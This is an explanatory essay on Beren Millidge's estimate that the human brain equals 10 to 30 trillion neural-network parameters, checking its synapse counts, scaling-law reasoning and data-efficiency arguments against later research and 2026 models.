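# Beren Millidge's "The scale of the brain vs machine learning"

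## What the essay asks and the terms it uses

"The scale of the brain vs machine learning" is an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge, dated 6 August 2022. Millidge estimates how large the human brain would be if it were a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers, called parameters, and researchers usually measure its size by how many it has. Millidge's estimate for the whole brain is 10 to 30 trillion parameters. The language models used for comparison in the essay had a few hundred billion, so the brain estimate was 10 to 100 times larger.

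Millidge earned a doctorate in machine learning and computational neuroscience at the University of Edinburgh. In August 2022, Millidge was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, working on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain learns by predicting its inputs and correcting its errors. According to the Brain Network Dynamics Unit's *A warm welcome to Beren*, the research goal was to merge machine learning with neuroscience and so understand how intelligence works in brains and eventually in machines. Millidge blogs as Beren and now leads the technical teams at the AI company Zyphra.

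The essay starts from the fact that the brain is the only general intelligence anyone has seen. Even small animals behave flexibly in a complicated and uncertain world. A sensible first step in judging how close machine learning is to doing the same is to compare brains and machines on the same scale. Others had already estimated the brain's capacity and drawn conclusions about when AI would match it. Millidge wanted to redo the calculation personally to understand it, and chose the units used in machine learning.

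That choice assumes that a connection in the brain plays roughly the same role as a parameter in a network, and that having more connections or parameters leads to more ability. Researchers have measured the second relationship in some detail for networks, but much less well for brains.

### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other neurons and sends out a pulse of its own if those signals add up to enough. Signals cross between neurons at synapses, which vary in strength, and much of learning consists of changes in those strengths.

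An artificial neuron is a calculation that multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The weights make up nearly all of a network's parameters. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

A synapse corresponds most naturally to a weight, since both set the strength of a connection from one unit to the next. The essay therefore counts one synapse as one parameter. The number of neurons matters only indirectly, through the number of connections each neuron has.

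Artificial neurons have always resembled biological ones only loosely. They descend from a simplified model of brain cells that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in the 1940s. Quanta Magazine (2025) quotes the science historian Matthew Cobb, who calls that model "complete rubbish" but credits it with laying the groundwork for today's AI systems. Millidge does not claim that the two are the same. The essay estimates an effective parameter count, which is the number of network parameters judged equivalent to a brain or brain region. Most of the uncertainty comes from judging that equivalence.

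The essay works in orders of magnitude (OOMs) because the uncertainty is large. One OOM is a factor of ten, and two are a factor of a hundred. At this resolution, the difference between 16 trillion and 20 trillion is negligible.

### Tokens, compute and the rule C = 6ND

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The exact ratio of tokens to words depends on how a model splits its text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. A common rule of thumb, used in the table of models in Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, is that a token is about three quarters of a word.

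A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, while processing speed is measured in FLOP per second. The two units look almost alike in print, and confusing them would invalidate any comparison with the brain.

A simple formula ties compute to the other two quantities:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model reads in training. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain the factor of six in *Agentic Large Language Models*. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which comes to 2N operations per token. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, another 4N. The total is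 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole run.

OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports training it on 300 billion tokens. Six times 175 billion times 300 billion is 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). A machine doing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to do this many, so companies spread such runs over thousands of chips.

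Under this formula, N alone does not determine C. Two networks with 10 trillion parameters each could differ a hundredfold in training compute if one were trained on a hundred times as much text as the other.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as parameters, data or compute grow. For language models, the error is the loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the actual next token.

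Kaplan and colleagues trained a large set of models, ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss followed a power law. When neither data nor training time limited the model, the loss was proportional to N raised to the power −0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 0.95, and increasing them tenfold multiplies it by 0.84. The returns diminish steeply but predictably, with trends that spanned more than six orders of magnitude. This regularity makes it useful to compare sizes. If the brain is two orders of magnitude larger than a language model, a scaling law at least suggests what kind of improvement that increase in size might bring.

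But it suggests this only for the loss, which is not the same as ability. Wei and colleagues documented tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness comes from all-or-nothing scoring, and that smoother measures show steady improvement on the same tasks. Either way, nobody can tell from a scaling law alone how large a network must be to do a particular thing that people do.

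### How Chinchilla changed the advice on data

Since C ≈ 6ND, a company with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended the larger model. Their fit implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice, and nearly all the biggest models of the next two years were trained on around 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

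In March 2022, a few months before Millidge's essay, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues overturned the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split between parameters and data in three ways. All three gave nearly the same result, that the two should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a model should have about three times the parameters and train on about three times the text.

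They traced the disagreement partly to the schedule of step sizes used in training. Training normally takes large steps at first and ever smaller ones towards the end, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule for all their models. A short run measured partway through that schedule looks worse than it would with a schedule cut to its own length. Kaplan and colleagues therefore underrated what models could learn from modest amounts of data, which contributed to their conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Most of their models were also much smaller.

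One of the three methods fits the loss with an explicit formula, which makes the point easy to see:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. van Duijn and colleagues give the fitted values as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Gopher, a model from the AI company DeepMind with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the size penalty is 0.05 and the data penalty is 0.25. Most of the avoidable error therefore came from too little data, and making the model larger could have reduced the error by at most 0.05.

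Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with Gopher's compute budget. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula above, its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, which add up to less than Gopher's. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6%, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on nearly every test they tried, though they acknowledged that the comparison rests on only two large training runs.

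Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule for compute-optimal training, which means choosing the model size and amount of data that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times the number used for GPT-3. The rule doesn't include the cost of running the model after training. Developers who expect many users now often train a small model on far more data than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta trained LLaMA-3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

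The new advice meant that the essay could no longer use a model's parameter count as a proxy for everything else about it. It also raised an awkward question about how people learn from far less text than any of these models, which Millidge addresses separately.

### The models used as yardsticks

The essay measures the brain against three language models: GPT-3, Gopher and Google's PaLM. Chinchilla comes in as the reason to worry about data.

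| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | about 770 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The token count for PaLM is calculated from its compute and size using C ≈ 6ND. By the Chinchilla rule, all three models used for comparison were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on. The essay is slightly wrong about Chinchilla. A footnote gives it 80 billion parameters and describes it as outperforming both PaLM and Gopher, but Hoffmann and colleagues did not compare it with PaLM.

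Models have since grown much larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, within about one OOM of Millidge's figure for the whole brain. The total somewhat overstates the effective size of such models, because they use only a small part of their parameters on each token. Kimi K2, a predecessor from 2025, has a trillion parameters, of which Epoch AI counts 32 billion as active at a time. The three models that Millidge used apply all their parameters to every token, so their total and active counts are the same.

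Millidge seems to have edited the essay after its date of 6 August 2022, so some sentences may not date from the first version. The essay cites Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, as evidence about hearing, but OpenAI didn't release Whisper until September 2022, according to Real Python's *Whisper*. The essay also gives Whisper 1.2 billion parameters, while the largest version has 1.55 billion, but this makes no difference to order-of-magnitude estimates. The language models in the table all predate August 2022.

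### The headline figure and how sure Millidge was

The estimate that the brain has 10 to 30 trillion parameters comes from counting neurons and synapses region by region. That is 19 to 56 times the size of PaLM and 57 to 171 times the size of GPT-3, so "one to two OOMs" (orders of magnitude) is a fair summary.

Millidge calls the exercise "pretty uncertain", citing unreliable data and crude assumptions, but would be surprised to find the conclusions wrong by more than one to two OOMs. That margin is as wide as the gap being measured. If the estimate is two OOMs too high, the brain has the equivalent of 100 to 300 billion parameters, a range GPT-3 had already reached in 2020. If it is two OOMs too low, the brain has the equivalent of 1,000 to 3,000 trillion, and PaLM was more than three OOMs smaller. The essay's optimism about machine learning therefore depends on the central estimate being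 either about right or too high.

The figure also leaves out speed. A parameter count describes how much learned information a network can store. The number of operations it performs per second depends on how often those parameters are used, which in a brain means how often its neurons fire. Millidge's method would give the same number for two brains with the same synapses but different firing rates. The essay never estimates the brain's FLOP per second, whereas Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which it does not mention, builds on such an estimate. Millidge addresses compute only in terms of money, by scaling up the cost of training GPT-3 in proportion to the number of parameters.

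## How the essay counts the brain's parameters

### The sum

Millidge estimates the brain's parameter count by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses each neuron has. Good figures for individual regions of the human brain were hard to find, so Millidge takes rough proportions from an atlas of the mouse brain. The totals are for the human brain, which has 86 billion neurons, with 16 billion in the cerebrum and 70 billion in the cerebellum. The cerebrum is the large upper part of the brain, and Millidge treats its neurons as belonging to the cortex, the folded outer layer that handles perception, language and planning. The cerebellum is a smaller structure at the back that helps coordinate movement.

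At 1,000 synapses per neuron, the cortex has 16 trillion synapses and so 16 trillion parameters, about 90 times as many as GPT-3.

The cerebellum has more than four times as many neurons but far fewer synapses. Nearly all its neurons are granule cells, tiny cells with about five synapses each. It also has some 15 million Purkinje cells, which have between 10,000 and 100,000 each:

70 billion × 5 = 0.35 trillion

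15 million × 10,000 to 100,000 = 0.15 to 1.5 trillion

Together these total 0.5 to 1.85 trillion. Millidge gives 0.5 to 1 trillion, which omits the upper part of the range, but the difference is small compared with the 16 trillion for the cortex.

Subtracting the cerebellum's 70 billion neurons from the brain's 86 billion leaves 16 billion. Millidge rounds this up to 20 billion, which gives 20 trillion parameters, and adds 1 trillion for the cerebellum. The essay's range for the whole brain, 10 to 30 trillion, is this total of 21 trillion with a margin of about half on either side. Rounding up is a little generous, but it leaves room for deeper structures such as the hippocampus (memory and navigation) and the basal ganglia (learning from reward), which Millidge estimates have 100 billion to 1 trillion parameters each.

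The essay describes the brain as 10 to 15 specialised networks, each between one and ten times the size of PaLM, with very fast connections between them. A thin layer of inborn circuitry surrounds these networks, setting goals and controlling things like alertness. This layer has few parameters but strongly influences behaviour.

### How many synapses does a neuron have?

The result depends most on the figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron. Millidge cites a range of 1,000 to 10,000 for pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex. He uses the low end, arguing that other types of neuron probably have fewer synapses and that 1,000 is easy to work with.

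Millidge's estimate of 16 trillion synapses in the cortex is probably too low. *Scale of the Human Brain*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, cites an estimate of 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex. These average 7,000 synapses each, for a total of 140 trillion. The average already includes the smaller neurons that Millidge wanted to allow for. AI Impacts had not checked the underlying studies, but the textbook figures it collected for the cortex range from 60 to 240 trillion, and even the lowest is nearly four times Millidge's.

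Millidge applies an average of 1,000 synapses per neuron to the cortex, where the actual average is much higher. That figure is more accurate for the whole brain, because most of its neurons are granule cells with almost no synapses, but Millidge counts those cells separately, at five synapses each.

AI Impacts uses two rough indicators to estimate the whole brain's synapses from the neocortex's. The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume and uses 44% of its energy. If the number of synapses is proportional to volume or to energy use, the whole brain has 1.3 to 2.3 times as many as the neocortex, or 180 to 320 trillion. Quanta Magazine's figure of 100 trillion connections is lower, but still more than three times the top of Millidge's range.

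With 180 to 320 trillion parameters, the brain would be 330 to 590 times the size of PaLM and 1,000 to 1,800 times the size of GPT-3. The gap would be about 2.5 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, compared with one to two in the essay. This is still within Millidge's margin of error, but a single input uses up most of that margin, even before considering whether a synapse is equivalent to a parameter.

### Matching regions to models

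Language models don't need to see or walk, so Millidge also compares individual brain regions with models that do a similar job. For language, Millidge uses Broca's area and Wernicke's area, which have long been associated with producing and understanding speech. They cover 3 of the roughly 50 Brodmann areas, the numbered regions on a standard map of the cortex, which gives an estimate of about 6% of the cortex. This estimate is crude because Brodmann areas differ a lot in size. Millidge assigns about 30% of the cortex to vision and about 7% to hearing.

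The table applies the same shares to both synapse counts.

| Function | Share of cortex | Millidge's estimate | At 140 trillion synapses | Model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 6% | 400–700 billion | 8.4 trillion | PaLM, 540 billion |
| Vision | 30% | 3–5 trillion | 42 trillion | Stable Diffusion, 0.9 billion |
| Hearing | 7% | 0.7–1 trillion | 9.8 trillion | Whisper, 1.55 billion |

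The essay miscalculates the language regions' parameter count as 400 to 700 billion. Six per cent of 16 billion neurons is 960 million, which would give about 1 trillion parameters. PaLM would then have about half as many parameters as the language regions, which is still a close match by the essay's standards.

Millidge was surprised that PaLM and the language regions seemed to be about the same size. Language models also seemed to be about as good at language as people, "to within an OOM [order of magnitude] or so". The models were better at some tasks and worse at others, especially abstract logic and staying consistent over a long text, which may depend on other parts of the brain. Broca's and Wernicke's areas also do work that a language model doesn't, such as controlling the muscles used in speech. Millidge concluded that if similar size gives similar ability, then a synapse and a parameter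 contribute about equally to ability, and the brain and machine learning follow roughly the same scaling law for parameters.

This is the essay's only evidence for equating one synapse with one parameter, and it's weak because it rests on a single data point and nobody measured the human side. A footnote adds that if the brain were trained as efficiently as Chinchilla, its language ability should be about an order of magnitude above the best models of the time, comparable to a Chinchilla with 700 billion parameters. The higher synapse count also weakens the match, since it would make the language regions about 16 times the size of PaLM. Language models that equal people at language would then need far fewer parameters than the brain needs synapses.

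### Why vision and hearing do not fit

By Millidge's estimates, the visual cortex is 3,000 to 6,000 times the size of Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. The auditory cortex is 450 to 650 times the size of Whisper, which transcribes speech with close to human accuracy. If the brain and the models were equally capable per parameter, image models would have had to grow by another three to four orders of magnitude to compete with people. Millidge didn't believe this, because the models were already too good. Using a different synapse count wouldn't remove the discrepancy, since it would multiply the estimates for language, vision and hearing by the same factor.

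The essay suggests that vision networks may be more efficient than the brain, or that the brain may be solving a harder problem. Millidge expanded on this in a 2023 follow-up post, which gives the essay's estimate for the visual cortex as about 100 billion parameters, although the original figure was 3 to 5 trillion. The post therefore describes a gap of two orders of magnitude between the visual cortex and vision networks, but the essay's numbers give about three and a half, which makes the puzzle considerably worse.

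Millidge found it most plausible that the comparison is unfair, because the visual cortex has to deal with moving scenes, two eyes and constant eye movements, while an image generator makes one still picture at a time. Models that handled video properly might need to be 10 or 100 times larger. Something similar probably applies to hearing, since people also locate sounds, follow one voice in a crowd and recognise music, none of which Whisper has to do.

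Another difference is weight sharing. Many vision networks slide one small filter, such as an edge detector, across the whole image, so the same few weights serve every position. The brain cannot do this because each patch of the visual field has its own neurons and synapses. Each patch needs its own edge detectors, so the synapse count includes the same filter many times. Millidge doubted that this fully explains the difference in parameter counts, because newer image models and Whisper rely mostly on transformers, the architecture behind language models, and much less on sliding filters.

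Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI, replied that transformers share weights too. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and applies the same weights to each. A chip is fast enough to work through the patches in turn, whereas neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, so the brain has to process the whole image at once. Cannell also argued that language should be different because it is highly abstract, and more abstract subjects have less repetition to exploit. At small scales, by contrast, the physical world behaves the same everywhere, so a few parameters describe a great deal of it.

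This is a good answer for the early stages of vision, where the repetition is greatest, but it is less convincing for hearing. Much of the weight sharing in an audio model is across time, with the same weights applied to successive moments of sound, and the auditory cortex also reuses the same synapses from one moment to the next. The later stages of vision, which recognise objects and faces, should also have less repetition.

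Another possibility is that parameter count is a poor measure for diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. These start from random noise and remove it over many passes through the same network, so each parameter is used many times. The brain can also process an image repeatedly, but it has to recognise a predator in a single pass. Whisper is not a diffusion model, so this explanation does not apply to hearing either.

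The remaining two explanations concern language models. One possibility is that people had misjudged them, and GPT-2, which is more than a hundred times smaller than GPT-3, already had human-level ability spread thinly over an enormous range of subjects. Millidge thought this very unlikely after using the models. The other is that developers trained language models so inefficiently that the same ability would fit into a network 10 to 100 times smaller. Millidge also thought a hundredfold reduction was unlikely.

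A year later, Millidge had changed position. *Addendum to the Surprising Parameter Efficiency of Vision Models* (2024) attributes most of the puzzle to badly trained language models. By then, models with 7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3, which is 25 times larger, mainly because developers had learned to train on far more text. Millidge now estimated that human-level vision and hearing need 1 to 10 billion parameters, and thought that models with 70 billion covered most of the human range in language. Language still needed about one order of magnitude more parameters than the senses, and the brain looked "deeply inefficient" in its use of parameters.

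This undercuts the essay's main argument for parity. If 70 billion parameters are enough for language, the 400 to 700 billion that Millidge assigned to the language regions is 6 to 10 times too many, and the 8.4 trillion implied by the higher synapse count is 120 times too many. The essay's total may therefore be too low as a count of synapses and too high as the size of the network needed to match them. These errors would be in opposite directions, but there is no particular reason for them to cancel out.

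### Is a synapse worth one parameter?

Millidge lists several ways the equation could fail, including a difference in precision. Networks usually stored each parameter as a 32-bit number, while a synapse is noisy and probably holds only a few bits. This difference matters less than it seems because networks can also work with coarse numbers, and developers often compress finished models to four bits per parameter. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, as 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at four. Synapses also have abilities that ordinary weights lack. For example, they can change on a fast and a slow timescale at once, which gives the brain a kind of short-term memory in its connections.

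Neurons are also more complicated than artificial ones. They can adjust their own thresholds, and chemicals called neuromodulators change how whole regions respond over seconds or minutes. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine that "you would have no idea where to put that in a neural network". Millidge argues that all this barely changes the parameter count, though it may well help the brain adapt on the fly. Even if it amounted to five extra learned numbers per neuron, it would add half a per cent or less to the count for a neuron with 1,000 or more synapses.

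Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, are harder to dismiss. An artificial neuron just adds up its inputs, but in a real one, inputs that arrive close together on the same branch can set off a small local spike, so the effect of one synapse depends on its neighbours. Millidge admits to having no good model of how much this adds.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure the complexity of a single neuron. They fed realistic patterns of input to a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal neuron and trained artificial networks to reproduce its output. They needed a network with seven layers to do this accurately. It had around 600 to 900 artificial neurons, according to *In the Spotlight*, a summary from their research centre, ELSC. If every cortical neuron counted as that many artificial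 ones, each with as many parameters as the real neuron has synapses, Millidge's estimate of 16 trillion parameters would rise to roughly 10,000 to 14,000 trillion.

The effort needed to imitate a device does not measure what the device has learned. Much of the seven-layer network presumably reproduces the electrical behaviour of the cell membrane, which is similar in every neuron of that type and doesn't store memories. Simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor takes thousands of times more work than doing the same sum directly. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses this comparison to argue that a machine does not need to copy neurons to match them.

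Simpler models of a neuron also do quite well. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that two layers were enough to predict a pyramidal cell's average firing rate. In *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023) simulated a cell from the hippocampus with 2,200 inputs. A two-layer model explained 96% of the variation in the cell's voltage, about as much as deep networks did. It did badly on the small spikes from the dendrites, which strongly influence exactly when the cell fires. Adding layers did not help capture these spikes, so Kim and colleagues had to give the model's units some internal dynamics that let a unit respond briefly and then stop.

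Models of this kind still need only about one weight per synapse, plus a few extra numbers per branch. This suggests that dendrites make the neuron a better processor without adding many learnable parameters, so Millidge's count could still hold. However, both experiments used simulated cells, and it remains unclear how much of this dendritic processing the brain uses.

The most serious objection in the other direction comes from Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Byrnes estimates how much the brain has learned instead of counting its synapses. He argues that about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores knowledge that language models also have, such as vocabulary, grammar and facts about celebrities and insects. Judging by the size of language models, that knowledge should compress into about 10 billion bits. The whole cortex would then hold 100 billion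 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes, which is also what a person would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits per second for 25 years. Spread over 100 trillion synapses, that is 0.001 bits per synapse.

The brain uses many synapses to store little information, partly because the visual cortex lacks weight sharing. Byrnes guesses that the brain also needs more synapses because a synapse calculates as well as stores, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses.

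Byrnes later raised the limit to about a trillion bits, after a reader brought up Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At four bits per parameter, a trillion bits would fit into 250 billion parameters, which is between GPT-3 and Gopher in size and 40 to 120 times smaller than Millidge's total. Cannell objected that people are more capable than language models, so they can hardly know a hundred times less. Byrnes replied that people's advantage is in working out how to do unfamiliar things, which depends more on how the brain learns than on how much it has stored.

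In the same correction, Byrnes conceded that learning seems to require much more capacity than the finished knowledge takes up, perhaps because the learner has to keep track of many possibilities that turn out to be false. The same is true of artificial networks, which is why developers can train a large model and then compress it. This helps Millidge, because it makes it fair to compare brains and artificial networks by capacity, as a parameter count does, even if both contain far less information than they could. Byrnes's figure is a better guide to how small a finished system could be than to the size needed for training. The comparison also depends on how efficiently the brain learns, which Millidge calls a huge open question.

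### The models of 2026

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as Kimi K3. News reports often round this up to 3 trillion. 刘 (2026), in *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*, calls it the largest open-weight model in the world. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so outsiders can check its size. Millidge's estimate of the brain's parameter count is about 4 to 11 times larger, and a count of 180 to 320 trillion synapses is about 65 to 115 times larger.

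Kimi K3.1 Pro sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time, as 问舟 reports, fewer than in GPT-3. But its total parameter count is the better number to compare with synapses, because Millidge counts every synapse in the brain, including those on neurons that are silent at a given moment. By that measure Kimi K3.1 Pro is already 4 to 7 times the size of Millidge's language regions, though only a third of the 8.4 trillion that the higher synapse count gives. It also does more than language, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

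Vision has turned out to be harder than the small image models of 2022 suggested. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a row of coffee mugs, and the model must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. Current models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

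These results support Millidge's first explanation, that the visual cortex does much more than an image generator. Stable Diffusion can draw a row of mugs but cannot answer questions about one, so its 0.9 billion parameters are not a fair measure of human vision. The 2024 figure of 1 to 10 billion for human-level vision looks too low for the same reason. But Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at ordinary visual tasks. Since the models score this high on a single try, their remaining errors may be due more to unreliability than to being several orders of magnitude too small.

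## Training data, compute and cost

### How much a person can read and see

The Chinchilla result showed that training data matters as much as model size, and people have far less text to learn from than language models do. Millidge estimates an upper limit for a person by imagining someone who reads 250 words a minute nonstop for 80 years. Eighty years is 42 million minutes, so this person reads about 10.5 billion words, or 14 billion tokens. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on more than 20 times as much text, and Chinchilla on 100 times as much.

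People actually take in far less than the ceiling. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, assumes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. That comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. The leading models of 2026 train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as many and perhaps a million times.

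Millidge's calculation for images is wrong. He assumes 60 frames a second for 80 years and gets 2.5 billion images, but that is the number of seconds in 80 years. Multiplying by 60 gives about 150 billion frames, or about 100 billion after subtracting eight hours of sleep a night.

Millidge is still right that this is much less than all the video on YouTube, because the correction doesn't change the length of the footage. Eighty years is 700,000 hours, and YouTube holds far more than that. But the claim that people see too little by the standards of large-scale machine learning no longer holds. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), the writer Gwern estimates that a picture contains as much information as a few hundred or a thousand tokens. At 250 tokens a frame, 150 billion frames would be nearly 40 trillion tokens, about as much as the largest text collections used to train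 open models.

Most frames are almost identical to the one before, so the eye's output is a better measure. A 2026 LessWrong post estimates this output from recordings of guinea pig retinas, which suggest that each optic nerve fibre carries about 10 bits per second. With a million fibres per eye, a small allowance for the second eye and 200 million waking seconds, a 12-year-old has received 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text.

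People are therefore short of text but not of data in general. But the visual data may not help much with anything except vision. In a reply to the post, Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of sensory input is visual, yet people blind from birth are just as capable wherever sight isn't needed. Patel and Gwern make a similar argument. The shortage of language data still needs an explanation.

### Why people manage with so little text

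Millidge describes two explanations as the ends of a spectrum. Scarce data may limit human intelligence, in which case the brain has a huge surplus of parameters to compensate. Or the brain may learn more from each example and so follow a different scaling law, in which data matters much less. Millidge thinks greater data efficiency is more likely, perhaps with some surplus parameters as well, and gives four arguments for this view without treating them as conclusive.

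One possible reason people need less data than language models is that they choose their experience. A few words and facts are very common in text but most are rare, so a particular rare fact may hardly ever appear in the random web pages a model is trained on. A curious person can look for it. In theory this could account for the whole gap, as Gwern acknowledges, but children don't seem to explore very cleverly. They watch the same video hundreds of times and try things in a new game more or less at random. Careful ordering of the material doesn't seem to explain the gap either. According to the LessWrong post, it brought little improvement in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text.

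Millidge also expects that evolution selected strongly for data efficiency if data was the bottleneck. AI developers had mostly been short of compute, so they had less reason to work on data efficiency. Later research supports the claim about developers. The LessWrong post reports that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. It also describes a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues, who trained a model to write new documents based on related ones in its training set. Adding these documents gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given. These gains are useful but tiny compared with a 50,000-fold gap.

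Millidge's third argument compares species. He supposes that small monkeys, and maybe even mice, see and hear roughly as much as people do, yet evolution kept enlarging the visual and auditory cortex. That would be odd if extra parameters were nearly useless without extra data. By the Chinchilla formula, going from 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters lowers the loss by less than 0.02, a small gain for a tenfold larger cortex. But nobody knows whether similar numbers apply to vision. The argument also works better for monkeys than for mice, for which the premise is wrong. A mouse lives for about two years and has around 50,000 fibres in each optic nerve, compared with a million in a human's.

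People learn many tasks from fewer examples than machines need, but the comparison is uneven because people already know a lot when they start. Dubey and colleagues showed the effect of this knowledge in 2018 with a simple platform game, as the LessWrong post describes. When they disguised the objects so that players could no longer recognise ladders, keys and monsters, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Machines can also do well with little practice. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of each game and plans with it, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play. It did badly at games that require long exploration, scoring 100 on one where people score about 70,000.

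Millidge was also unsure how good the brain's learning rule is. Artificial networks use backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to adjust every weight. The brain probably can't do this, because a synapse has access only to local signals. Backpropagation is very efficient, so the brain's substitute could well be worse, which would lower the brain's effective parameter count. But evolution has had a long time to improve the brain's rule, and Millidge suspected that better methods than backpropagation exist.

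The evidence since then favours backpropagation. Gwern and the LessWrong post both report that none of the proposed brain-like learning rules beats it on large networks. These rules include predictive coding, which Millidge was researching at the time. The brain's actual rule is still unknown, but if it is no better than backpropagation, people's data efficiency must come from something other than the learning rule.

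### Can size explain the gap?

By 2026, much of the argument was about whether the brain's size could explain how little data it needs. Patel argues that it can't, using the Chinchilla formula, which adds a penalty for too few parameters to a penalty for too little data. In a compute-optimal model, the size penalty is about 0.82 times the data penalty. An infinitely large network has no size penalty, so its data penalty could be 1.82 times as large for the same total loss. Since the data penalty falls only with the 0.28th power of the number of tokens, this reduces the data needed by a factor of 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. The remaining gap in data would still be a factor of thousands.

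This is a strong argument if loss is a fair measure of people, but it may not be, because people are bad at predicting the next token. Gwern notes that even GPT-2 appears to do better. For an infinitely large network with 14 billion tokens of reading, the formula gives a data penalty of 0.59, twice Gopher's two penalties combined. People probably are worse than Gopher at predicting text, so the brain could be on the same curve for prediction, but the formula can't explain why people reason so well.

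The LessWrong post argues that most of the gap disappears on closer inspection. People start with knowledge from years of seeing and acting, and they probably plan and replay events in an internal model of the world. The brain is also very large. Its 150 trillion synapses would make it 15 times the rumoured size of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. An animal's lifetime limits how much it can experience, but more food can support more synapses, so evolution should produce big brains that learn from little data. This is Millidge's surplus-parameter explanation, which the post treats as one cause among several.

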